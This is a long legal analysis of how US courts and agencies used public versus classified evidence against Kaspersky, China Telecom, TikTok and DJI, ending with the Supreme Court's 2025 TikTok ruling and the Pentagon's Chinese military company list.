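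Kaspersky argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The government conceded that the law singled out Kaspersky, so the court had to decide whether the ban was a punishment. The most important test compares a law's burden with its stated purpose. If the burden is far out of proportion, a court may infer that the purpose is a pretext.

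Kaspersky argued that Congress had milder options. Congress could have set an end date for the ban, let the company keep its federal customers if it left Russia, or banned its products but not its services. It could also have relied on the ordinary procedure for excluding government contractors, which has more safeguards. Tatel answered that each alternative either protected federal computers less well or helped Kaspersky very little. The contractor procedure, for example, would have stopped new contracts but left in place the software already installed on agency computers.

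He also rejected the argument that Congress should have written a general rule for every security company with operations in Russia. Experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky in particular, and Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first.

Tatel relied on the company's complaint and on public congressional records, which he used to establish what Congress had heard, not whether it was true. The court therefore held that a ban was a reasonable response to the warnings without finding that they were accurate, so it did not need classified evidence.

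He stressed that the law restricted only the government's purchases and compared it to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". Everyone else in the United States could still buy Kaspersky's software.

### The 2024 ban on sales

The Commerce Department issued a final prohibition against Kaspersky in June 2024. It acted under rules based on Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019 to protect the supply chain for information and communications technology. The rules let the department prohibit transactions that pose an "undue or unacceptable" risk and involve a supplier subject to the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as Russia. The Kaspersky decision was the first final prohibition under the rules, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024).

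This time the company had much more notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) sets out the sequence:

1. In August 2021 the Department of Justice asked Commerce to review Kaspersky's sales.
2. Commerce confirmed that its rules covered them, and in May 2022 it sent the company a subpoena. The two sides met twice that year.
3. After consulting other agencies, Commerce gave Kaspersky an initial determination in October 2023, with its reasons and a proposed ban.
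4. Kaspersky briefed officials in December and replied in writing in January 2024.
5. Commerce issued the final ban in June. New sales had to stop on July 20 and updates to existing customers on September 29.

The Commerce Department said it had reviewed Kaspersky's documents, unclassified information from other agencies and public sources. It did not claim any support from classified evidence. Kaspersky did not dispute that it was subject to Russian jurisdiction or that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, but it disagreed with the conclusions Commerce drew from those facts and offered measures to reduce the risk.

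Commerce's bureau found that the measures changing Kaspersky's American operations and staff would do little while employees in Russia could still reach the systems. Kaspersky said its staff there saw only data that could not identify a person. Officials replied that company leaders could change this policy at will, and that the software's license terms listed device identifiers and location among the data it collected. Kaspersky also described safeguards against inserting malicious code. Officials answered that the company could do harm without inserting any, by telling Russian hackers which devices had a weakness or by holding back an update that would protect them.

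Kaspersky had also opened its source code to outside inspection after the 2017 directive, and in 2024 it said it had proposed letting a trusted third party verify its products. Commerce's published decision does not discuss such checks, but its reasoning suggests why they might not have been enough. An inspector can look for hidden flaws in a given version of the code, but Kaspersky could change daily which signs of a threat its software looked for. Inspecting the code also would not show whether the company had withheld a warning or passed on information about a customer's computer. Continuous checks on updates and data traffic would cover more of these risks.

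Commerce faulted the technical proposals partly because none was "completely effective", a standard that few security measures could meet. The department withheld the appendix containing its detailed answers from the public because it included Kaspersky's confidential business information. This protected the company, but it also kept independent experts from checking the government's technical reasoning and judging how close the proposals came to meeting the standard.

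### China Telecom's license

A phone company needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under Section 214 of the Communications Act to carry traffic between states or abroad. The FCC first gave China Telecom's parent permission for international service in 2001. In 2007 the subsidiary promised the FBI and the Justice and Homeland Security departments that it would take "all practicable measures" to protect American records and would tell them about any application it made to the FCC. The FCC made these promises a condition of the subsidiary's international licenses.

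In April 2020 several departments recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom's permissions. The FCC asked the company to explain why proceedings should not begin, and the company filed a 72-page brief with 15 exhibits. The FCC opened proceedings that December, took public comments, received another 62 pages from the company, and revoked the permissions in November 2021.

Judge Harry Edwards of the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). On appeal, China Telecom did not dispute that the Chinese government ultimately owned it, that a 2017 Chinese law required phone companies to cooperate with state cybersecurity inspections, or that its equipment could monitor unencrypted traffic and reroute American communications through China.

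The FCC had also found that the company broke its 2007 promises. China Telecom disclosed in 2016 that it had stored some American records abroad in 2013 and 2014, although it had promised to warn the government first. In March 2021, people in China could still access American records through a shared database. The company had also failed to report two FCC applications. These findings were public evidence of past misconduct, but not of spying. Edwards held that the security risk and the broken promises were each enough to justify revocation, so the company could have lost its license even if it had kept every promise.

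China Telecom argued that due process entitled it to see more of the government's evidence and to have a live hearing before a neutral decision-maker. Edwards applied the *Mathews* factors and accepted that the company had a significant interest in its license. But he thought further procedure would add little, because the company disputed the FCC's conclusions and not the main facts.

### Whether the judges used the classified filing

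The FCC had said in its order that the classified evidence was "not necessary" to its findings but supported them further. Edwards and his colleagues gave that evidence no weight when they reviewed the findings. They did examine it in camera, because China Telecom had suggested that it might contain something in the company's favor, and they reported that it did not.

This check protects a company if officials are hiding a document that plainly clears it. It is less reliable when a document's meaning depends on technical context. Given a strange routing record, an engineer at China Telecom might see an innocent explanation that three judges would miss.

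The FCC's commissioners had seen the classified evidence before they voted, and it may have made ambiguous public evidence look more serious to them. The FCC said it did not need the classified evidence, but that evidence could still have influenced the commissioners. The risk was smaller because many of the central facts were undisputed.

### Evidence from surveillance

The classified filing included evidence from electronic surveillance of China Telecom, conducted under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Unlike the rules for most classified evidence, FISA requires the government to notify the target before using this evidence against it, even in a licensing case. China Telecom therefore learned that the government had monitored it, but not what the government had found.

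Judge Henderson, who had written *Ralls*, explained the procedure for reviewing surveillance in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022). A trial court decides whether the surveillance was lawful. If the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, the trial judge examines the material ex parte and in camera. The judge may show some of it to the target if that is necessary to decide the question. Even if the surveillance was lawful, the judge must disclose whatever due process requires.

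China Telecom asked for the government's surveillance applications and the results of the surveillance. The trial court refused in September 2021, holding that the government had gathered the evidence lawfully and could keep it secret. The company appealed, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the loss of its license without relying on the surveillance evidence. The court ruled the same day that this made the disclosure dispute moot, and it vacated the trial court's order. If the government wants to use the material against China Telecom in another proceeding, it must go to a trial court again.

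The appeals court thus never decided when due process entitles a company to see surveillance evidence in a licensing case. The government can often avoid that question. If its public evidence is enough to justify the agency's decision by itself, the government can also show the agency secret evidence and may never have to defend the secrecy on appeal.

### Foreign control as a reason to act

The argument against each company was that a hostile government wanted to spy on or sabotage American systems, had the power to make the company help, and could use the company's products or networks to do it. The argument did not require proof that the company had done anything wrong.

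The FCC had already refused a license to China Mobile on this reasoning in 2019, as the D.C. Circuit later recounted. It also revoked the permissions of China Unicom's American subsidiary, which had failed to dispel the agency's security concerns. A divided Ninth Circuit upheld the revocation in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024). Similar reasoning about foreign control supported the law against TikTok.

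China Telecom called the case against it "mere speculation" about what might happen. Kaspersky said it posed no more risk than similar companies. Both objections reflect a real difficulty, since a company can correct bad conduct but can't change the laws of the country that governs it. China Telecom argued that it could not "conceivably" satisfy the FCC, because the problem was a change in American policy toward China.

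The government answered that the damage might be done by the time it had proof. Edwards agreed that the FCC "need not wait for a risk to materialize". He cited American indictments in 2018 of Chinese intelligence officers, hackers and a state-owned company, although none was against China Telecom. Tatel reasoned similarly about Kaspersky, weighing the chance of an intrusion against the harm it could do.

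That answer is strongest when an agency is choosing software for its own computers, because it can switch suppliers at modest cost and an intrusion could be disastrous. It is weaker for a nationwide sales ban, which also binds private customers who may accept the risk.

One advantage of relying on foreign law rather than secret intelligence is that the company can read the argument and reply. Kaspersky could have hired its own expert to answer Maggs if it had received his report in time. But the same argument applies to almost any technology company under Russian or Chinese jurisdiction, so it can't fully explain why officials acted against one company before another. Intelligence about that company may explain the choice, but no court has to test that intelligence if the public evidence is enough to uphold the decision.

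## The TikTok divestiture law and the Supreme Court's 2025 decision

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has large operations in China. The American government made the same argument about foreign control against ByteDance that it had made against Kaspersky and China Telecom. But about 170 million Americans used TikTok to publish and watch videos, so a ban would also restrict speech, and courts examine the government's reasons more closely when the First Amendment is involved. The government defended its 2024 law against TikTok partly with classified evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) without using that evidence.

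### From the 2020 orders to the failed talks

ByteDance relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018, after buying the video app Musical.ly. CFIUS began asking about that purchase in 2019. On August 1, 2020, it concluded that TikTok could not adequately reduce the security risk and referred the matter to the President, as Judge Douglas Ginsburg recounted in the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024).

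On August 6, 2020, President Trump invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to prohibit certain transactions with ByteDance. On August 14 he used a separate power, acting on the CFIUS referral, to order ByteDance to sell the assets that supported TikTok's American operations. Two trial courts blocked the first order because it went beyond what the Act allowed. ByteDance challenged the second in the D.C. Circuit, which paused the case in February 2021 so that the Biden administration could negotiate.

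TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15 email exchanges over the next two years. It made its last proposal in August 2022:

- A new American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would operate independently of ByteDance, and the government would approve its key managers.
- ByteDance would lose most of its access to Americans' personal data. It could still receive public posts, some encrypted identifiers and certain other data.
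- Oracle, the American cloud-computing company, would inspect the source code, including the algorithm that recommends videos. In some circumstances the government could order TikTok to shut down in the United States.

Officials rejected the proposal because some American data would still go to China and ByteDance's executives would still direct parts of the business. They did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises and doubted they could detect violations. TikTok called the shutdown power a "kill switch", but officials could use it only after detecting specified breaches.

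The officials also argued that even if Oracle verified every line of code, China could exert influence through commercial features of the platform that a code review would not expose. The Commerce Department raised a similar objection to Kaspersky's safeguards.

TikTok did not get the agreement it wanted, but it had far more opportunity to answer the government's concerns than Ralls or Kaspersky had before officials acted against them. It voluntarily adopted some of the proposed measures. By then the administration had decided that only a sale would be enough, and it turned to Congress.

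### Closed briefings before the votes

In public, officials described what China might do with TikTok. At a House hearing, Representative Diana Harshbarger asked FBI Director Christopher Wray whether the Chinese government had used the app to collect information about Americans for purposes other than targeted ads and content. Wray would only call it a "possibility", The Intercept (2024) reported. When she asked how the FBI was investigating, he said he would see whether a classified briefing could cover any specific work.

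On March 7, 2024, the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a classified hearing on the bill. According to Phillips's *Here's the transcript of the secret briefing*, the speakers included David Newman, a national security official at the Justice Department, and an intelligence official named in the transcript only as Jonathan. The committee then approved the bill unanimously.

NTD's *TikTok Bill Gaining Bipartisan Support Ahead of House Vote* reported that the Justice Department, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence briefed the whole House on March 12. The House passed the bill the next day by 352 votes to 65. Senators received their own classified briefing a week later. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it "very powerful", according to The Hill's *Senate Intelligence Chair aims to declassify aspects of 'powerful' TikTok briefing*.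 Congress added a version of the bill to a larger spending package, which the Senate passed by 79 votes to 18 on April 23. President Biden signed it the next day.

Some members who knew the intelligence were not convinced. Sara Jacobs, who sat on the House Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, voted no after reviewing it. In *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against TikTok Ban* (2024), published by her office, she called the bill "a blunt instrument for serious concerns" and said American data brokers routinely sell the same kind of personal data. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, opposed the bill because he thought a democracy should not shut down media platforms, according to a statement from his office (2024). Another member complained that nothing in the House briefing "was unique to TikTok", according to Engadget's *Senators ask intelligence officials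 to declassify details about TikTok and ByteDance*.

Jacobs and Himes objected to the remedy but did not deny that China posed a threat. Voters could have judged the remedy for themselves if they had known how serious the threat was. But the complaint that the evidence was not specific to TikTok concerned what the intelligence showed, so nobody outside the classified briefing could check it.

Senators from both parties wanted at least some of the material made public (Michigan Public, *Senators push to declassify TikTok intel and hold a public hearing*, 2024). In a letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked for it to be declassified (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2024). They called TikTok a weapon in the hands of the Chinese government, but cited news reports for their specific allegations, such as that ByteDance had spied on American journalists.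 On the day of the Senate vote, Hendrix and Lennett argued that lawmakers owed the public far more detail (*The US Government Must Show Its Cards on TikTok*, 2024). Carrie Cordero, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, later said that Congress should have insisted on more transparency before passing the law (Allyn, *Court to decide who can see secret evidence US has filed*, 2024).

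### What the Act required

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act forbids app stores and internet hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application", but it does not make it illegal to own or use TikTok. The Attorney General can sue companies that break this rule for large penalties.

An app can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The President must determine that the sale ends the foreign adversary's control and rules out any continuing operational relationship with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

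Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the Act, so the ban would apply to them automatically after 270 days, on January 19, 2025. The President could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

For any other company, the President must first find that its app poses a significant threat to national security. The app must let users share content and have more than a million monthly users. Apps mainly for product, business or travel reviews are exempt. A foreign adversary (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) must also control the company, and ownership of at least 20% by people or firms based in one of those countries is enough. At least 30 days before making the finding, the President must publish a notice and send Congress a public report. The report must describe the specific security concern and the assets the company would have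 to sell, and include a classified annex.

Another company would receive a written public explanation before the President acted against it, but the Act contains no such explanation for TikTok. TikTok argued that Congress should have made findings. Ginsburg answered that Congress need not compile a record as an agency does. He added that TikTok had in some ways received more process than the Act requires for other companies, because officials had negotiated with it for so long.

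### The secret filings and TikTok's objections

The Act sent any challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit. ByteDance and TikTok sued there, as did two groups of users. The government answered with a brief and sworn statements from three officials, one each from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the Justice Department. It redacted parts of these documents and asked to give the full versions to the judges alone. TikTok calculated that the government wanted to keep secret more than 15% of its brief and 30% of its evidence.

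According to *The TikTok Case Will Be Determined by What's Behind the Government's Black Lines* (Berman and Rozenshtein, 2024), nearly half of the brief's section on national security, the central issue, was blacked out. Only three short paragraphs remained of a subsection on why China might use TikTok in its offensive cyber strategy. Readers often could not tell, even in general terms, what the hidden evidence was meant to prove.

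The government also filed a transcript of the March 7 hearing, releasing a heavily redacted version in August 2024 and giving the judges a classified one in September. But the classified version also left out the secret testimony of the intelligence and FBI officials, according to the Justice Department's *Notice of Filing Classified Transcript Ex Parte and Filing Amended Redacted Transcript* (2024). The department said it knew of no earlier civil case in which a court had received such testimony. Instead, it offered the officials' sworn statements, which it said rested on the same body of intelligence. The judges therefore could not compare what the officials had told Congress with what they told the court.

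TikTok asked the court to reject the secret material, arguing in part that it was not in the formal record before Congress. Berman and Rozenshtein found this unconvincing, since classified briefings had "undoubtedly" played a major part in the law's passage. They took more seriously TikTok's claim to have found factual mistakes in the public part of the government's case. If so, the secret part could contain others that TikTok had no chance to find.

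TikTok disputed, for example, that it collected users' precise locations and that its recommendation engine was in China. On the second point, Ginsburg accepted that the engine now ran in Oracle's cloud, which made the government's description imprecise. But TikTok's own witnesses had said that ByteDance would keep developing the engine's code, partly in China, so the correction did not help the company. The judges could reach that conclusion because both sides had given evidence on the point.

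As a fallback, TikTok proposed that the court appoint a special master, such as a trial judge, to examine the secret filings and recommend ways to reduce the unfairness. It asked the court to suspend the Act in the meantime. Berman and Rozenshtein thought the idea was worth the delay because the case had started in an appeals court and so had no trial record, and because a ruling based on hidden facts would be hard for later courts to apply.

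They still thought the judges might rely on the classified evidence. The Ninth Circuit had recently done so in a case over what Twitter could publish about government surveillance orders. It said that part of its First Amendment analysis depended mainly on classified material it could not describe. Jameel Jaffer of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, instead expected that the government would have to justify the TikTok law on the public record.

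### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Jaffer was right. On December 6, 2024, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Act on the "unredacted, public filings" alone, although it let the government file the classified material. Because it had decided the case, it dismissed the requests for a special master and a temporary suspension as moot.

Ginsburg assumed that the Act had to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test. Under that test, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work about as well. The government cited its interests in stopping China from collecting data on Americans and from secretly manipulating what they saw on TikTok, and Ginsburg accepted both. He also rejected TikTok's claims that the Act denied it equal protection, punished it without trial and took its property without compensation. None of these was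 the claim Ralls had won, that it was entitled to notice and a chance to reply.

The public evidence about data was fairly strong. Officials described how Chinese hackers had stolen federal personnel files and the financial records of 147 million Americans. Chinese law requires companies to give the state access to their data. Former TikTok employees had said that colleagues shared American users' data on systems that ByteDance staff in China could reach. TikTok also damaged its own case when its witnesses, trying to show that a sale was impractical, stressed how closely the American app was tied to ByteDance.

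The evidence on manipulation was weaker. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, though it said ByteDance and TikTok had censored content elsewhere at China's request. Ginsburg found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction. He added that the lack of evidence of manipulation in the United States might reflect the government's limited ability to monitor the platform. This is possible, but a company can't easily rebut a claim of a threat when even a lack of evidence is treated as consistent with it.

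Ginsburg gave great weight to the government's assessment of the risk. TikTok argued that its 2022 proposal was a less restrictive alternative and that the parties disagreed about facts, such as whether Oracle could review the code. Ginsburg replied that these were disputes of judgment, and that the government would win even if the court resolved every supposed factual dispute in TikTok's favor.

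This deference made the secret evidence unnecessary. The judges asked only whether officials had good enough reasons for their distrust, and the public record was enough to decide that. If they had decided for themselves whether Oracle's checks would work, they might have needed to know what American intelligence had learned about ByteDance. Deference therefore kept TikTok from losing on evidence it could not see, but it also made the public evidence much harder to challenge.

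Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test. He pointed out that Congress had restricted foreign control of radio since 1912.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

TikTok went to the Supreme Court on December 16. The company had stressed in its earlier request to suspend the Act, *TTI v. Garland Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), that the government relied heavily on secret filings while admitting it had no evidence that China had ever misused the app in the ways the government feared. The justices took the case on December 18 and heard argument on January 10, 2025. On January 17, two days before the ban was due to take effect, they unanimously upheld the Act in an unsigned opinion with two concurrences.

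The justices first considered whether the First Amendment applied. The Act regulates who controls a company, and the Court had never treated that kind of rule as a direct restriction on speech. But a ban would plainly burden TikTok's users. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied.

The justices then chose intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law targets speech for its content. The justices found that the Act did not target content, because Congress wanted to keep Americans' data from China regardless of what anyone said on TikTok.

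The Court based its opinion on that interest in data. If a user lets TikTok read a phone's contact list, the app can collect the names, photos, job titles and notes stored there, including those of people who have never used TikTok. The government feared that China could use such data to track federal employees, prepare blackmail or spy on companies. TikTok did not seriously dispute what it collected or how China might use it, but argued that China had better ways to get the information it wanted and so was unlikely to demand the data.

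The justices answered that courts must give "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, especially on national security, where information is hard to obtain. Congress only had to draw a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used TikTok in this way. The justices found support for that inference in China's long effort to collect data on Americans and its legal power over ByteDance. They also gave Congress latitude in choosing a remedy, so TikTok could not win by showing that a milder measure might have been enough.

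The opinion did not endorse the government's other argument, which concerned secret manipulation of content. TikTok argued that this motive was about speech and should trigger strict scrutiny of the whole Act. The justices replied that Congress would have passed the Act for data protection alone. They relied on a House committee report that dealt overwhelmingly with data, and they found no legislator who had disputed the data risk.

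The justices addressed the classified evidence in a one-sentence footnote, writing that their "holding and analysis are based on the public record". The Court had received the sealed material on January 3, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The justices did not say whether any of them had read it. In China Telecom's case, the D.C. Circuit had looked through the classified material for anything that might help the company, but neither it nor the Supreme Court reported doing so for TikTok.

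### Gorsuch and Sotomayor

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He was pleased that his colleagues had not considered evidence that the government had "shielded from petitioners and their counsel". He wrote that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns". He cited *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court said that the government must usually disclose its evidence so that the person it accuses can try to show that it is untrue.

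Gorsuch thought there might be a way to use classified evidence while giving the other side a similar chance to reply. He suggested that Congress or the committee that writes federal court rules consider the question.

He also would not accept "covert content manipulation" as a reason for the law, because editors of all kinds make choices their readers can't see. He had serious reservations about whether the Act was neutral toward content. But he found the public evidence on data compelling and thought officials had explored the alternatives. He complained that two weeks was too little time for a case of this size and called his views tentative.

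Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed with the Court on a point unrelated to secrecy. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, while she would have held that it did, because TikTok engages in expression when it selects and arranges videos. She joined the rest of the opinion, including the footnote on the public record.

### What the ruling does and does not establish

The Court held that Congress may force the sale of a communications platform that a foreign adversary can control if the public record reasonably supports a fear that the adversary will take users' data. TikTok's size, the data it collected and China's power over its owner justified singling it out, but the Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law targeting any other speaker would need a separate analysis.

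The Court neither approved nor forbade the use of secret evidence against a company. In the footnote, the justices stated only what they relied on, not that they had to disregard the rest of the evidence. Gorsuch read the footnote as recognizing that the Court had "no business" considering secret evidence, but no other justice joined him. *TikTok* therefore did not resolve whether due process permits a decision that depends critically on classified material, a question the D.C. Circuit left open in 2010.

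The evidence the Court used was not entirely independent of the classified file, because it included the public portions of statements by intelligence officials who had drawn on classified reports. When such an official swore that China had spent years building datasets on Americans, TikTok could read the claim but not all the evidence for it. Well-known hacks supported that claim, but a court should be more careful when an official's public conclusion has no public support.

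Critics can also object that secret evidence influenced Congress before the case reached any court. The justices deferred to a prediction that members had formed partly in closed sessions where nobody spoke for TikTok, and no judge corrected any bias or mistakes in those briefings. The House committee voted unanimously right after a classified hearing, and senators from both parties described their briefing as alarming.

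This objection is serious, but the public case was more than a cover for the secret one. CFIUS had reached its conclusion in 2020, long before the briefings, and many of the main facts about TikTok's data and Chinese law were public. The courts also required the public record alone to support the prediction. Under that approach, a classified briefing can persuade Congress to pass a law, but the government can't use it in court to make up for insufficient public evidence.

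The approach works less well for checking what worried Congress. The justices concluded from a public report that concern about data would have been enough to pass the Act. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the ban, read the unredacted parts of the March 7 transcript and found repeated references to the possibility that China would manipulate content. The Justice Department's witness also talked about data, so the transcript does not contradict the Court. Still, if the hidden testimony was mainly about the algorithm, the Court may have upheld the law for a reason that mattered less to the members of Congress who heard that testimony. The justices could not have settled this from the government's classified transcript, because it did not include the intelligence officials' testimony.

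### A year without enforcement

Biden said in his last days in office that he would leave enforcement to his successor. TikTok shut down in the United States that weekend and came back within hours, with a message thanking Trump. After taking office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days, as Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts.

Trump renewed the delay four times in 2025, although Congress had allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. In September he determined that a proposed joint venture would count as a qualified divestiture. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, a year after the ban was due to begin. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15% of the new company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, under the Act's 20% threshold for foreign control.

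Under the deal, the new company would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance's own American businesses would still handle advertising and online shopping. The deal went further than TikTok's 2022 proposal because ByteDance gave up majority ownership of the company in charge of American data. But it again depended heavily on Oracle's supervision. Officials had told the D.C. Circuit that this supervision was inadequate while ByteDance remained in control. Congress had also demanded an end to cooperation on the algorithm. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the deal achieved that, and the Act leaves the decision to the President.

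The threat may have been real despite the delay. The government partly feared that data would slowly accumulate on young people who might later work in sensitive jobs, and such a danger can be serious without being immediate. A new president may also weigh the same intelligence differently, or use the threat of a ban to get a better deal. Wiggin predicted in January 2025 that the ruling would give the administration an advantage in negotiations.

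The delay weakens the argument for having rushed the case. TikTok kept collecting Americans' data under ByteDance's ownership for a year after Congress's deadline, and the administration accepted that risk. Yet because of that deadline, the Supreme Court had only a month to decide the case. A special master could have used the extra year to examine the classified filings and tell the judges how much of them TikTok's lawyers could safely see.

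## DJI and Hesai: the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Congress named TikTok in the 2024 law itself, so courts had no agency decision to review. Congress only described the kinds of company that belong on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and left the Secretary of Defense to name them. A listed company can therefore ask a judge whether the Secretary had enough evidence and adequate reasons. In August 2026 three listed companies did so and won at least part of their cases within two weeks.

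### How a company gets on the list

Congress first told the Pentagon to identify "Communist Chinese military companies" in 1998 and widened the definition in 2004, according to Chief Judge James Boasberg's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). In March 2021 the same court temporarily blocked the designation of the phone maker Xiaomi under that older law, writing that the Pentagon's errors did "not inspire confidence" that it had made the decision carefully.

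The current list comes from Section 1260H of the defense law for fiscal year 2021. The Secretary can list two kinds of company, provided they operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The first kind has certain links to the Chinese military, the security services or a few state bodies, such as the industry ministry and the commission that manages state-owned firms. The second is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. A company can count as a contributor if, for example, it knowingly receives state help through certain science programs, has premises in a special zone or holds a military production license.

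In December 2024 Congress widened both routes. The first had required ownership, control or acting as an agent, but now an affiliation is enough, meaning a "close formal or informal association". Congress expanded the second to include companies that the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion".

The June 2026 list has 188 companies (Holland & Knight, 2026). The newcomers include Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026). Some entries are far from what most people would call a military company. For example, the solar manufacturer JA Solar is listed only because it received state assistance through two official titles, "Little Giant" and "Single Champion", according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

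### The consequences of a listing

Americans may still buy from a listed company. But since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with one, and it may not hire a firm whose lobbyist also represents one. The Department of Homeland Security is under a similar contracting ban, and the Department of Energy may not give listed companies certain grants and loans.

From June 30, 2027, the Pentagon's ban will also cover listed companies' goods and services bought through other contractors, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Universities are already barred from using Pentagon money for fundamental research with a listed company or with its equipment. The President must also report to Congress every two years on whether any listed company belongs on a separate Treasury list of companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy or sell.

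The list began as a report to Congress, and Congress attached most of these penalties later. The penalties strengthened the companies' due process claims, because a listing now takes away legal rights as well as harming their reputations.

### What the Pentagon publishes

The 2024 amendments require the Secretary to publish a justification for every company on the unclassified part of the list. Previously, he did not have to publish any reasons. The amendments also added the provision for secret filings to the judge.

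The Pentagon's justifications are short. Its whole entry for Tencent, the Chinese internet company, is that it "is indirectly affiliated with the PLA", the People's Liberation Army. Tencent can see from this which part of the statute the Pentagon used, but not which customer, investor or research project it had in mind. The company can ask for reconsideration after the listing and send evidence, but it would have to guess what to rebut.

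The Pentagon gives its fuller reasoning in an internal report on each company. DJI received a redacted copy of its report while it was suing over an earlier listing. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other companies, first saw excerpts of the file behind its listing after it sued.

### DJI and the redacted finding

The Secretary first listed DJI in October 2022, without warning. DJI asked him to remove it, but he refused. He listed it again in January 2024 and a third time in January 2025, after DJI had sued.

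In the report behind the 2025 listing, the Secretary found that DJI was knowingly receiving Chinese state assistance and that it contributed to China's defense industry. He redacted part of his explanation for the first finding and all of it for the second.

The readable part of the first finding shows that the Pentagon needs little public evidence. A Chinese planning agency with military links had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status held by more than 1,600 others. The Secretary cited a news article reporting that such centers receive tax breaks and cash subsidies. DJI replied that this proved only that it was eligible for the benefits. Garcia thought it reasonable to infer that a company would use a tax break available to it, especially since the article also described other subsidies that DJI had sought and received. DJI's lawyers wrote in their brief that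 the company had never received help through this status, but such statements by lawyers are not evidence.

DJI also complained that the Secretary had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which it said had the same status and made products with military uses. Garcia answered that the Secretary did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. The Secretary can therefore list a company without showing that it is more dangerous than the ones he leaves off.

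The second finding was harder to defend because nobody outside the government could read the reasons for it. The trial judge had upheld it based on other material, without reading the redacted section.

This resembles the method that the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court used when they upheld the TikTok law on the public record, but those courts were reviewing an act of Congress. Congress does not have to give reasons for a law, so a court can ask whether the public evidence supports it. An agency must give reasons, and under the *Chenery* principle a court can uphold the agency's decision only for those reasons. Section 1260H leaves the decision about each company to the Secretary, and a judge who finds a different reason can't know that the Secretary would have listed the company for it.

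A judge can normally compare the government lawyers' brief with the agency's decision to see whether the lawyers have invented a new justification. For DJI, that comparison required the redacted text.

An agency can avoid the problem by giving adequate public reasons, as the Federal Communications Commission did for China Telecom. The Pentagon withheld its only explanation of DJI's contribution.

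### What the trial judge can do now

The government asked the appeals judges to read the classified record. They declined and left that to the trial judge, because appeals courts do not normally review evidence before a trial court has.

Garcia set no test for deciding whether DJI or its counsel may see any of the classified evidence. The 2024 amendments permit a secret filing, but he did not treat them as barring DJI's access. The *Chenery* principle gives DJI no right to access, because it requires the judge to look at the Secretary's own reasons but not to share them.

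DJI's victory may also be narrow because it depends on a reading of the statute that the appeals court assumed without deciding. Both sides agreed that the Secretary had to find a contribution in addition to state assistance. But the statute can be read to mean that any company receiving such assistance automatically counts as a contributor. If a later court adopts this second reading, the finding that Garcia upheld could be enough for a listing, and the redacted section would no longer matter.

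In its June 2026 list, the Pentagon gives new grounds for listing DJI, including a direct affiliation with the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force. That ground falls under the first route, which does not require a contribution to the defense industry. DJI could therefore defeat the redacted finding and still be on the list. Garcia said it was unclear whether the new grounds had factual support or could sustain the listing on their own.

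### The argument DJI left out

DJI also argued that the Secretary had denied it due process by listing it without advance notice. To show that it had a protected interest, DJI relied on the stigma-plus test. A company can meet this test by showing that it is automatically excluded from government contracts or that stigma largely shuts it out of its trade.

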